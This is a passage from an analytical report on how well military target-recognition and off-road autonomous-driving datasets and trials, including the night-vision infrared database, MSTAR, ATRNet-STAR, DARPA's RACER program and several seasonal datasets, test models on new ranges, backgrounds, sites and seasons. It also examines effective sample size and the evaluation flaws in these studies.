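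Sami and colleagues trained a classifier on a random 70 percent of the frames from all nine ranges. It correctly identified 99.45 percent of the vehicles in the remaining frames from 3 kilometers. Their classifier had an easier task than YOLOatr because they had already cut out each vehicle and resized it to a standard scale. Still, the images from 3 kilometers contain enough information to tell the vehicles apart, at least for a model trained on other frames from the same videos.

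A simple check would be to shrink the test frames taken at 2.5 kilometers by a sixth and run YOLOatr on them. If it still scored about 0.99, target size alone could not explain the drop. A new collection could separate the causes better by using a zoom lens to make a vehicle at 3 kilometers fill as many pixels as one at 2.5. This would change the ground and the air but keep the target the same size in the image.

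The size of the drop also depends on the task. When Safdar and colleagues used the detector only to find vehicles, without identifying their type, it scored 99.6 percent at 4 and 4.5 kilometers, the distances they had trained it on, and between 73 and 78 percent at 5 kilometers. That is still a large drop, but such a detector might help a crew decide where to look.

### Why 32,400 frames can carry the information of 36

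The 0.996 is also less impressive than it looks. The database has one infrared video of each vehicle for each range and time of day, so test frames from the training ranges must come from the same videos as the training frames. Successive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and a vehicle at 10 miles an hour moves only 15 centimeters in that time. If researchers choose 70 percent of the frames at random for training, a test frame has a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one of its two neighbors in the training set, so a model can do well on such a test by memorizing training frames.

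Mital and colleagues make the same criticism of much of the research on this database. They describe the videos' backgrounds as "stationary and similar" and successive frames as almost identical, and warn that scores from such splits can be unrealistically high. In their own experiment, they trained a detector on vehicles facing within 20 degrees of two opposite directions and tested it on vehicles roughly at right angles to those. The detector scored 90.0 percent mAP, which they then raised with synthetic images. Their split is a fairer test of whether a model recognizes a vehicle from a new angle, but it doesn't test the model in a new place because the desert background stayed the same.

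Repeated frames also reduce the effective sample size, as with the five drives past a truck in snow, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose we record a 1 for each frame in which a detector finds the vehicle and a 0 for each frame in which it doesn't. If n frames were independent, the variance of their average would be the variance of a single frame divided by n. But if each frame has a correlation ρ with the other m − 1 frames of its video, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is therefore:

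n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For one vehicle in the night-vision database, n is 32,400 and m is 1,800. The correlation depends on the detector, and 0.5 is an assumption for illustration. It gives 32,400 / (1 + 1,799 × 0.5), or about 36. Other values give these results:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 32,400 |
| 0.01 | 1,706 |
| 0.1 | 179 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 18 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the effective sample about 95 percent smaller than the apparent one. At a correlation of 1, each video counts as a single observation.

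Suppose the detector finds the vehicle in 90 percent of the frames. If all 32,400 frames were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. With an effective sample of 36, it is about 10 points, so another detector that scored 93 percent might be no better.

By the formula, doubling the length of every video to two minutes would leave the effective sample at 36, while filming twice as many separate videos would raise it to 72. Keeping only one frame a second would reduce the effective sample from 36 to about 35 and save nearly all the labeling work. In real videos, neighboring frames resemble each other more than frames half a minute apart, but the conclusions would be much the same.

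Even 36 is too high for judging how the detector would perform elsewhere, because the formula treats the 18 videos as independent when they share a desert, a set of cameras and a vehicle. The sample contains only one desert, so its frames can't be used to calculate how much deserts differ.

### Recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle

Radar researchers have studied repeated backgrounds more thoroughly. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's path into a detailed image, and it works in darkness and through cloud. The usual test set is MSTAR, a U.S. government collection from the mid-1990s with ten types of military vehicle. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) reports that the radar resolves details of about one foot and that the images show each vehicle from all around at one-degree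 intervals. Researchers normally train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees.

MSTAR controls angle very well, but its background hardly changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that MSTAR covers three grasslands and that most of the public images come from one of them. A model can score well by recognizing the grass around each vehicle.

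In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and left only a thin frame of ground around the edge. A network trained and tested on these frames correctly identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With the full images, it scored 99.1 percent.

Liu and colleagues built a newer collection to replace MSTAR. Between April 2023 and October 2024, they flew a drone with two radars around 40 types of civilian vehicle in China. The five scenes were a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The collection has 194,324 images, although Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

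A standard test on this collection is to train a model on the sandstone and bare soil scenes and test it on the other three. Shaya's network scored 96.8 percent on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the new ones. Limiting the images to a square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, raised the score on the new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the network's reliance on the background had been lowering its score.

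Hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points. The square left visible was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle's box is about 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area was still ground. Buildings and trees also hide parts of some vehicles in the new scenes. As with YOLOatr, several things changed together, but this test includes a real change of place, and the loss is even larger.

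### What the collections cover

The main strength of these collections is control over angle and range, which lets researchers measure the effect of one factor at a time. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on the Chinese images at some downward viewing angles and tested them at others, always with 230 images per vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles helped only when it brought one closer to the test angle, a result that teams can use directly when planning flights. Liu and colleagues collected the images mostly between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. and without precipitation, so the images can't be used to measure the effect of rain or snow in the same way.

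| Collection | Place and date | What the team varied | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comanche set | Fort Hunter Liggett, April 1992 | Target, range, angle | Other sites and seasons |
| MSTAR | Mostly one grassland, mid-1990s | Vehicle, angle | Varied backgrounds |
| A.P. Hill tests | Virginia, July and September 1998 | Vehicle, range, angle, smoke, foliage | Other sites, winter |
| Night-vision database | Unnamed desert, 2006 | Vehicle, range, angle, day and night | Other sites, concealment |
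| ATRNet-STAR | Five scenes in China, 2023–24 | Vehicle, scene, angle, radar band | Rain, snow |

The night-vision database covers perhaps two of the 1,520 combinations of environment, season, light and weather described earlier: clear desert by day and by night, in one season. Its vehicles circle in the open, while a real crew would park under trees or a camouflage net. These limits are acceptable in a database meant for developing and comparing algorithms, but they become a problem when researchers present a score on it as evidence that a detector is ready for the field.

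Harr (1991), in *Training image collection at CECOM's Center for Night Vision and Electro-Optics*, wrote that field collections try to sample different targets, contrasts, backgrounds, angles and ranges, but that the variability of the real world limits them. The night-vision laboratory's alternative at the time was a terrain board, a model landscape that staff could arrange as they liked.

The armed forces also have much more data than they publish. *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (Knight, 2020) describes the Eglin Signature Data Center in Florida, which holds infrared and radar records of American and foreign vehicles. The records cover both parked vehicles with cold engines and recently driven ones, at all hours and in a variety of backgrounds and weather. Much of this data is classified, and a contractor needs a government sponsor to request any of it. Military developers may therefore have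 trained their models on far more varied scenes than the public databases contain, but outsiders can't check. Most of Eglin's images come from commercial test cameras rather than the sensors that military vehicles carry, so a model trained on them would still need testing with the camera it will use.

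## DARPA's RACER trials of off-road driving

Testers can't use stored recordings to judge how well a driverless vehicle drives, so they have to let it drive. From 2021 to early 2026, DARPA did this in its RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) program, in which vehicles steered themselves across desert, hills and brush.

The program focused on software. DARPA's *RACER* gives the minimum goal as matching a human driver's off-road speed. Earlier military systems had averaged no more than 2.5 meters a second (5.6 miles an hour) on complex ground, according to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for simulation proposals.

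### Shared vehicles and unfamiliar courses

DARPA chose three teams in October 2021, from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington. It gave them identical all-terrain Polaris buggies, about 11 feet long. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) lists several lidars, pairs of stereo cameras, color and infrared cameras, and radar among their sensors. When teams use the same hardware on the same course, differences between them come mostly from their software.

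Each vehicle recorded four terabytes of sensor data an hour. DARPA also gave the teams more than 100 terabytes of data it had collected over more than 500 kilometers in the Mid-Atlantic and on the West Coast. At four terabytes an hour, this amounts to about 25 hours of driving, which isn't much for two such varied regions.

The government chose the courses, and for the first phase DARPA planned routes of about five kilometers over natural ground, mostly without trails. Teams would receive coordinates for the boundaries, waypoints and finish. They could use GPS, but the signal might disappear or be wrong by 10 meters. They could also use a 1:50,000 map, on which a ditch two meters wide would be 0.04 millimeters across. The rules banned maps made on earlier runs, so a vehicle had to find rocks and ditches with its own sensors.

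DARPA planned for the vehicles to average 18 kilometers an hour (11 miles an hour) in the first phase, with a person intervening no more than once every two kilometers. In the second phase, they were to average 29 kilometers an hour with no more than one intervention every 10 kilometers, on courses of 15 to 30 kilometers or more.

### From camera and lidar to a driving map

Off-road driving software has to judge the ground itself, whereas software for road driving can rely largely on recognizing lanes, signs and other vehicles. Tall grass, for example, may or may not hide a boulder. *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024), JPL's account of how a RACER team judged terrain, describes X-Racer, which relies heavily on hand-written rules, and RoadRunner, a neural network trained on X-Racer's output.

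X-Racer builds its map in five steps:

1. A neural network labels the images from four cameras, using classes such as trail, ground, vegetation, rock and sky.
2. Three lidars measure the shape of the surroundings. The software discards points that look like dust and gives each remaining point the label of the matching part of the image.
3. It collects the points in a grid of 20-centimeter cubes, which extends 50 meters from the vehicle in each direction.
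4. It finds the lowest occupied cube in each column and applies further rules to estimate where the ground lies under vegetation. It can ignore branches more than 2.5 meters up, so that the vehicle can drive under trees.
5. It gives each 20-centimeter square of ground a risk from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), based on slope, roughness, drops and obstacles.

A planner then looks for a fast path through the low-risk squares, 30 times a second.

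The risk in the fifth step is a conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst part of a range of possible outcomes. Suppose one square has ten equally likely values: eight of 0.1, one of 0.6 and one of 1.0. The ordinary average is 0.24, but the average of the worst fifth is 0.8. Poorly observed ground therefore counts as dangerous until the vehicle observes it more clearly.

X-Racer has two weaknesses at speed. It does not account for a hazard in its camera images until its lidars also return points from it, and lidar points are sparse at long range. It also takes more than 500 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a map, and at its top speed of 15 meters a second, the vehicle travels more than 7.5 meters in that time.

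RoadRunner replaces the five steps with one network that takes about 140 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels 2.1 meters. The main difficulty is turning flat images into an overhead map, because a pixel shows the direction of an object but not its distance. The network spreads the features it extracts from each part of an image along the line of sight, from 4 to 50 meters out, giving more weight to the distances it estimates to be more likely. It adds up the results in each square of the overhead map, combines them with the lidar data on the same grid, and predicts a height and a risk for every square.

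### How later observations label earlier images

To train such a network, developers need a correct map for every moment of the recording. Each map has 250,000 squares, too many to label by hand, so JPL gets the labels from what the vehicle recorded after that moment.

Suppose a camera records a tree 45 meters ahead, but the lidars return too few points to show whether the vehicle would fit under the branches. A few seconds later, the vehicle reaches the tree and X-Racer measures the clearance. The software shifts X-Racer's later map back to the vehicle's earlier position and uses it as the label for the earlier image. After training on many such examples, RoadRunner can predict from 45 meters away what X-Racer can measure only up close.

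The software combines maps from a 60-second window. Where they disagree about risk, it keeps the latest value to which X-Racer assigned high enough confidence. Keeping the highest value would have preserved early errors in the labels, because X-Racer often marks distant ground as impassable and corrects this on approach.

The method is inexpensive and also works on recordings of human drivers. But the labels omit any hazard that X-Racer fails to detect. Frey and colleagues give the example of wire fences, which lidars miss and image software easily misclassifies. Moving objects can also cause labeling errors. In one case, a car following the test vehicle caused a patch of open ground to be labeled as a hazard.

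### RoadRunner's scores on new ground

Frey and colleagues trained RoadRunner on 56 minutes of driving near Paso Robles, California. They tested it at a different location with similar hills and vegetation:

| Measure | X-Racer, test ground | RoadRunner, training ground | RoadRunner, test ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error of risk | 0.0216 | 0.0066 | 0.0113 |
| Precision for hazardous squares | 0.217 | 0.777 | 0.412 |
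| Recall for hazardous squares | 0.320 | 0.896 | 0.302 |

RoadRunner cut X-Racer's error by 48 percent. Frey and colleagues put the improvement at 52.3 percent, but that is the share of the error that remained. RoadRunner missed 70 percent of the hazardous squares on the test ground, compared with 10 percent on the ground where it had trained. The measure is strict, since placing a tree trunk one square off counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Still, the increase is large for a move within the same kind of landscape, and Frey and colleagues don't expect the network to adapt seamlessly to entirely new environments.

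A follow-up paper, *RoadRunner M&M* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2024), extended the map to 100 meters and compared the systems more fairly. The first paper had filled the gaps in X-Racer's map with the nearest available value, which added errors. The follow-up scored X-Racer only where it had made a prediction. X-Racer found 54 percent of the hazardous squares within 50 meters, and the new network found 27 percent. This comparison favors X-Racer, though, because the labels come from its own later maps. The network is more useful farther out. In one example, it marked a tree at 45 meters and a cluster of obstacles at about 80 meters, both of which X-Racer missed.

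Patel and colleagues also ran the network, without retraining, in a desert, on a beach, in a canyon and in dense forest. All its training data came from dry grassland and rolling hills. They judged the results by eye and were generally surprised at how good the maps were. But the network sometimes assigned no risk to small Joshua trees in the Mojave Desert, where DARPA held several of its experiments, and it mapped an overhead bridge as high ground. Without scores, we can't tell how common these failures were.

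In a live test on a 400-meter course in Pasadena, the vehicle reached all five waypoints at speeds of up to 12 meters a second. The new network mapped the distant ground, while X-Racer still mapped the nearest 50 meters using the old rules.

### The eight experiments

DARPA planned an experiment about every six months. In the table, a dash marks a detail missing from the public accounts. The table omits the number of interventions because these accounts don't include it for any of the eight experiments.

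| No. | Site and date | Terrain | Runs | Miles | Top speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fort Irwin, California, March–April 2022 | Desert with rocks, bushes and ditches | 40+ | About 80 | Just under 20 mph |
| 2 | Camp Roberts, California, September 2022 | Steep hills, slippery surfaces, ditches | — | — | — |
| 3 | Fort Irwin, March 2023 | Desert with rocks, bushes, ditches and trees | 55+ | 246 | About 25 mph |
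| 4 | Texas, late 2023 | Trees, brush, slopes, creek crossings | 30+ | 150+ | 30 mph |
| 5 | Fort Cavazos, Texas, by July 2024 | — | — | — | — |
| 6 | Planned for 2024 | — | — | — | — |
| 7 | Probably 2025 | — | — | — | — |
| 8 | Fort Irwin, probably fall 2025 | Desert | — | — | — |

The mileage for the first experiment is an estimate based on the 40 runs of about two miles each reported in DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). The announcement also describes the terrain at Camp Roberts but was published too early to include results.

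The third experiment has the fullest figures. According to DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023), the vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course. They averaged 10 miles an hour, well below the peak of about 25 and slightly below the 11 planned for the first phase. The hours may include stops, and the average combines all the teams, so one team could have met the target while another fell well short.

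It was also the first experiment with nobody on board, although a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle. Stuart Young, who managed the program, said the teams had gone faster while needing less interaction with the vehicles. The published figures do not show how many interventions there were. The planned limit of one every two kilometers would have allowed 198 over the 246 miles.

Much less public information is available about the experiments after the fourth. JPL (2024) reported that its team set new project records for speed and distance in the fifth, but gave no figures. The last experiment is covered by a passing mention in DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) and a 73-second video by Shortridge (2026), in *RACER*. The best-documented driving therefore comes from the first half of the program, before the software was finished.

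### New ground in Texas

The fourth experiment is the program's clearest published test of unfamiliar terrain. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes a 15-square-mile area where the two remaining teams, from JPL and the University of Washington, had never driven. The teams had no sensor data from the area, and DARPA gave them no practice before the official runs. In contrast, two of their three earlier experiments had been at Fort Irwin.

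The vehicles drove with nobody on board on courses of 3 to 10 miles, among trees, blocked ditches and creeks. They covered more than 150 miles and reached 30 miles an hour. This is good evidence that software developed elsewhere could drive them across this part of Texas, but it is hard to say how well, because DARPA doesn't report how many runs teams attempted, only those they completed. It also omits the hours on the course, which are needed to calculate the average speed.

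An intervention count would have been informative even from such a short trial. At the second-phase target of one intervention every 10 kilometers, there would be about 24 in 150 miles. With that count, the true rate would probably be between one every 7 kilometers and one every 16. The range would be wider if the interventions were clustered, for instance at one difficult creek.

The teams could improve their software only on site and during the experiment. This rule is realistic, since an army unit might do the same, but it means that the total combines a team's first run, which shows how its software copes with new ground, with later runs that may show how well the team has adapted. If a team needed ten interventions on its first five-mile run and one on each of the next 14, it would average 1.6 a run, although a unit entering the area for the first time would have faced ten. Publishing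 the results in order, with the software version for each run, would make this difference visible.

DARPA also reports equivalent results at night, again without figures. That is plausible for vehicles with lidar. Patel and colleagues found that camera images contributed little to their network's maps compared with the accumulated lidar data. If the other team's software relied on them similarly, darkness would have removed the less important input. Fog or heavy snowfall would be a harder test because both also interfere with lidar.

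A 12-ton tracked vehicle also drove more than 30 miles in Texas. It followed set routes to test its low-level controls and collect data, so those miles provide little evidence about perception.

### Retraining in a day

When the program ended, Young said that retraining a model for a new environment, which would normally take weeks, could now take a day. DARPA calls the perception software behind this the program's most significant accomplishment. It released no data with the statement and did not say which model the team retrained, how many hours of driving it used, or how well the vehicle drove before and after retraining. Young had a reason to present the technology favorably, because he encouraged private investors to take it up in the same announcement.

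The speed is believable. Labeling in hindsight avoids most of the hand labeling, which can take weeks. Frey and colleagues trained RoadRunner on a single graphics card in 16,000 steps. Assuming each step took a second, training would have taken under four and a half hours. At that rate, a team could collect an hour of driving in the morning, process it by midday and have a new model by night.

But a model that trains quickly may still drive badly. X-Racer's first step depends on a network trained on hand-labeled photographs and simulated images. If that network misclassifies plants in a new region, RoadRunner's labels will contain the same mistakes, and people may have to label new photographs by hand after all.

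A day is also slower than Young originally wanted. In 2020, he called for approaches that "automatically tune system parameters in real time", as quoted in Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA Project to Develop Enhanced Reactions for Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). He later gave the example, in AFCEA's *On Point*, of a dry lakebed at Fort Irwin that is firm and easy to drive on but "turns to mush" after rain. He wanted vehicles to adjust without waiting for a programmer. A storm can soften a lakebed within hours, so overnight retraining would come too late for a vehicle already on it.

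### Climates and seasons

All the sites that DARPA or the teams have named are in California or Texas. Of the four global environments in the Army's 2008 draft, these sites represent the dry and the humid temperate, but not the polar or the humid tropical. No published account describes an experiment in deep snow, jungle or prolonged rain. In its early plans, DARPA said that vehicles should handle moderate rain and snow, light fog and moderate dust, and some of this weather may have occurred during the experiments without being mentioned in the announcements.

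The teams saw somewhat more variety in their own development runs. NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) reports that the Carnegie Mellon team drove in western Pennsylvania and at an off-road park in Ohio. The University of Washington did part of its work in Ellensburg, east of the Cascade Mountains, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *New machine autonomy to enable military unmanned ground vehicles* (2024). It snows there in winter, so the team may have driven in some snow. Universities have tested other off-road models in snow. But these development runs do not replace a test on a course that someone else has chosen.

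The schedule also limited the range of seasons. Experiments held every six months starting in March fall only in March and September unless they are delayed, and the first three took place in those months. An interval of seven months would have put eight experiments in eight different months, including December, February and July, and lengthened the program by only seven months. Winter experiments would still have needed a northern site for snow.

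### Can adaptation replace coverage?

DARPA argues that fast adaptation makes these gaps less important. Young told AFCEA that deep learning can fail catastrophically outside its training domain, and the program's remedy was to learn the new domain quickly. This approach has considerable merit because an army can't sample every condition in advance or be sure where it will fight. If a team can retrain its vehicles in a day wherever they are sent, it can spend less on sampling places that may never matter. The Texas experiment gives this idea some support, although we don't know how much the vehicles improved there.

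Adaptation requires someone to collect local data. Soldiers tried the vehicles as robotic scouts in a 2025 exercise, and Young's example of a use for RACER is scouting 12 or 15 kilometers inside enemy territory. A unit can't first send a crew that far in to record an hour of driving. It could collect data on its own side of the line, which would work if the ground is much the same on both sides, but less well if, for example, the enemy holds forest and the unit holds fields.

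Vehicles also need to be tested where they can fail safely. The wet lakebed is as flat as the dry one, so a lidar map of its shape would not show that it is soft. The reliable way to find out is to drive onto it and measure how much the wheels slip. Deep snow poses the same problem because the lidar measures only the top of the snow. X-Racer may record a smooth surface, and retraining on those labels could teach the network to drive into a drift. If a vehicle gets stuck at Fort Irwin, a recovery crew can pull it out and the team gains a useful training example, whereas a unit on a mission would probably lose the vehicle.

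Adaptation therefore needs to be tested separately, which would take fewer trips than covering every condition. A team could drive two separate courses at a snowy site without changing its software. It would then spend a day retraining the software on data from the first course only, and drive the second course again with both the old and new versions. The difference in their performance would show how much a day of adaptation helps in snow. Running the new version on desert recordings would show whether it had become worse at recognizing obstacles there.

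Repeating this in each of the four global environments would take four visits, while seeing all 19 environments in every season would take 76. Four visits can't show that adaptation works everywhere, but if it failed in one environment, the army would know that it still had to collect data from that kind of terrain in advance.

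## Experiments that train in some seasons or sites and test in others

Researchers with recordings from several seasons or sites can leave one season or site out of training and measure the effect, without a new field campaign.

Testing a model in seasons or sites left out of its training isolates the effect of missing coverage better than a demonstration like RACER's Texas experiment. The model stays fixed, researchers know exactly which conditions it trained on, and they score competing models on the same recordings. In the Texas experiment, teams could change their software between runs, and DARPA published no comparable scores from familiar terrain.

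A model may still do worse in the missing season for two reasons: it never trained on that season, or the season is harder for any model. Researchers can separate these by training another model on the same number of hours from all four seasons. The errors below are invented:

| Training data | Error in summer | Error in winter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring, summer and fall | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| All four seasons | 1.1 m | 1.6 m |

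The winter error is 0.4 meters lower when the training data includes winter than when it doesn't. Most of the remaining gap between the seasons comes from winter conditions themselves. This comparison is missing from most off-road studies published so far.

### Predicting motion on snow without training on it

The clearest held-out-season experiment tests a model that predicts how a vehicle will move, not one that detects objects. In *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026) predicted the path of an all-terrain vehicle over the next five seconds from its recent motion, the planned steering and throttle, and an overhead map of the ground. The map combines lidar measurements of height and slope with visual features, which are numbers that summarize what each patch of ground looks like. Driving software can use such predictions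 to compare hundreds of possible maneuvers before choosing one.

The proposed model, SpatialBEV, looks up the ground under the tires' predicted position every tenth of a second and corrects its prediction accordingly. The simpler models in the comparison use the map or the camera image only once, at the start, or not at all.

Nye and colleagues trained the models on 2.2 hours of driving at a site called Gascola in spring, summer and fall. The test set was 2.1 hours of driving at Gascola and another site, Renegade, which has extreme hills unlike any in the training data. Winter driving in 6 to 9 inches of snow and on thick ice made up 34 percent of the test set, or about 43 minutes.

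The table gives the mean squared error in position, in square meters. The last column is an estimate that assumes the snow subset is the same 34 percent:

| Model | Snow | Full test set | Test set without snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle model (a formula for steering and speed) | 2.68 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Recent motion only | 2.54 | 1.99 | 1.71 |
| Camera image, read once | 2.34 | 1.77 | 1.48 |
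| Dense map, read once | 2.10 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| SpatialBEV, sparse map | 2.45 | 1.70 | 1.31 |
| SpatialBEV, dense map | 1.74 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

With a dense map, SpatialBEV's squared error was 17.1 percent lower than the best competitor's, both on snow and on the full test set. This means the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions was about 9 percent smaller. The improvement on snow is probably not due to chance in training, since repeating the training with four random starting points changed the error by only about 0.07.

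Nye and colleagues also scored the models on steep slopes and at high speed, and found that snow was the hardest condition for all of them. The only exception in position error was the bicycle model, which did slightly worse at high speed (2.83) than on snow.

By the estimate above, snow added between 0.8 and 1.1 to every model's squared error. The increase was about as large for the two models that use no images or maps, so the unfamiliar look of snow can't explain all of it. Snow and ice also change how the vehicle moves, because tires slip on ice and sink into snow. In one recording, ice broke under the vehicle and its tires got stuck in the new rut, but every model predicted that it would keep going.

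A model trained on snow might have learned much of this behavior, but Nye and colleagues didn't train one for comparison. They also don't report how much of the winter driving was on Renegade's steeper hills, which may account for part of the penalty.

The winter season may not have been entirely new to the best system, either. A lidar map has gaps where the sensor's view is blocked, and another network fills them in to make the dense map. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained that network on driving data from all four seasons. Unless Nye and colleagues retrained it without winter, part of their system had already been trained on snow. With the sparse map, SpatialBEV did worse on snow than the model that processed the camera image once.

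Nye and colleagues removed all samples with braking, because the vehicle's computer controls only steering and throttle. Their results therefore can't show how well such a model would predict a stop on ice.

Testers could reuse the study's method for finding difficult cases. It groups moments when the vehicle started in nearly the same state and received nearly the same commands, then ranks the groups by how far the resulting paths differed. In one group, the vehicle went farther on ice and downhill than on flat dirt. All the models made their worst errors in the top tenth of this ranking. After developers retrain a model, testers could run it on these recordings first.

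*Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system trained in spring and summer and tested in autumn and winter. A version that kept updating its description of passable ground as the vehicle drove did significantly better than a fixed one. This supports DARPA's case for adaptation.

### A drive through snow

Nye and colleagues also tested their models on a real vehicle, on gravel, dirt and steep banked turns rather than snow. They drove a 739-meter course once and a 524-meter course four times with each model. They could not run the dense maps on the vehicle. SpatialBEV needed one intervention, which they attribute to the path-following software, while the model that used only recent motion needed none.

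Triest and colleagues did drive in winter, on a course of about 1.4 kilometers with what they call "somewhat significant snow cover". Their system, TravSUITE, estimates how costly and how fast it is to cross each patch of ground, and learns this from about four hours of expert driving. The vehicle had to reach a series of waypoints on and off the trail. A safety operator intervened if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress:

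| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned costs, gaps in the map filled | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| The same, with extra caution on uncertain ground | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost rule, gaps filled | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned costs, gaps not filled | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |

Triest and colleagues attribute an 80 percent drop in navigation errors to combining gap filling with caution. They seem to have counted collisions twice, as collisions and as interventions. Interventions fell from four to one, or 75 percent.

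The training data covered all four seasons and included the test site, so neither the season nor the site was held out. The trial is evidence that a system trained partly on winter driving can get around a snowy course with little help. Some of its failures had nothing to do with snow. The version without extra caution planned a path straight through traffic cones on the trail, which shows that a test in a familiar season can still expose objects missing from the training data.

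### New places, vehicles and cameras

Triest and colleagues tested their system on recordings, including some from a site they had left out of training. The gap between the path the system planned and the path an expert drove averaged 1.39 on parts of the training site not used for training and 1.40 at the left-out site.

Error did not rise at the new site, but this may be because the new site was easier. A version without gap filling had an error of 1.77 on the parts of the training site not used for training and 1.54 at the new site. Measuring the effect of the move would also require a model trained at the new site.

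In July 2026, the same laboratory at Carnegie Mellon published a system for choosing a direction beyond the range of the lidar map. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026) used satellite images to work out which routes a vehicle could take from each place in their recordings. They then trained a network to recognize the start of such routes in the vehicle's camera images, so the system needs no satellite map when driving.

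They drove five courses, each 250 to 400 meters long and over 1,500 meters in total. The totals suggest one run per course for each method:

| Method | Interventions | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local map only | 16 | 504 s |
| Long Range Navigator (an earlier method) | 8 | 506 s |
| New network, trained only on routes people drove | 6 | 519 s |
| New network, trained on satellite-derived routes too | 2 | 326 s |

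Sivaprakasam and colleagues tested the network in a new environment on recorded images, without driving. They recorded the images from another vehicle with a wider camera view and compared the network's output with hand-drawn labels, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. The full network's F1 fell from 0.35 in the familiar environment to 0.24 in the new one. The version trained only on human driving fell much further, from 0.27 to 0.07, so the wider variety of training routes seems to have helped the full network generalize. But the place, vehicle and camera all changed at once, as several things did when YOLOatr moved to a longer range, so the drops can't be attributed to the new place alone.

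A German project funded by the Bundeswehr's equipment office measured a larger loss. In *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments*, Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues (2023) drove a modified Volkswagen through woods, fields and roads for a year and had people label 10,000 images pixel by pixel. Models trained on this data assign each pixel to a class such as bush, gravel or snow. A model's score for a class is the number of pixels it correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number that either the model or the human labelers assigned to it. The mean over all classes, called mIoU, runs from 0 to 100 percent.

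Hagmanns, Mortimer and colleagues (2024), in *Excavating in the Wild*, added 5,000 images from an excavator and a four-legged robot, many of them from quarries, landfills and construction sites. They report results for a network called DDRNet, which sorts pixels into broad categories such as vegetation and vehicles:

| Training | Original GOOSE test images | New sites and machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
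| GOOSE only | 70.2% | 36.8% |
| GOOSE, then the new images | 49.8% | 62.0% |

Before the network trained on any of the new images, its score on them was about half its score on the original test images. After it trained on some of them, it scored 49.8 percent on the original images, about 20 points lower than the 2023 model. Hagmanns and colleagues see the 49.8 percent as a sign of good generalization, but if the two teams trained the network in similar ways, it may also mean that the network forgot some of what it had learned.

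### Datasets that record season and weather

Most large off-road datasets mix the seasons in both training and testing. Mortimer and colleagues, for example, included every season in each part of GOOSE. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, since a model doesn't lose points because the test happened to contain more snow. But the scores come from models trained on all four seasons, so they can't show how well a model would perform in a season missing from its training data.

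ORAD-3D, a Chinese dataset, has the same limitation. For *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) collected 57,808 frames on 145 drives of about 100 meters each and sorted the frames by weather, light and terrain. Several of the researchers work at the Defense Innovation Institute in Beijing. They used a Mazda passenger car, which presumably kept them off the roughest ground. The best model scored 70.3 percent mIoU at marking where a vehicle can drive, but they publish no separate scores for rain, fog or snow.

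Only 343 of the 12,164 test frames show snow. An average drive has 399 frames, so all the snow in the test set could come from one drive. If so, even a score computed only on the snow frames would be close to a single observation.

Other teams have divided their data more strictly. *GO* (2025) splits each recording into time windows and leaves short buffers between training and test data, which prevents nearly identical frames from appearing in both. The test frames can still come from the same drive and weather as the training frames. *GOOSELoc* (2026) divides the ground into squares one kilometer across and assigns each square entirely to training, development or testing, with the seasons roughly balanced. This tests systems in new places but not in a new season.

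*FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2026) compared seasons more systematically. The team drove a robot a total of 64 kilometers along six routes in a boreal forest north of Quebec City, on 12 visits over a year. Temperatures on the visits ranged from −19°C to 18°C, and the snow was more than a meter deep in March. A weather station took a reading every minute.

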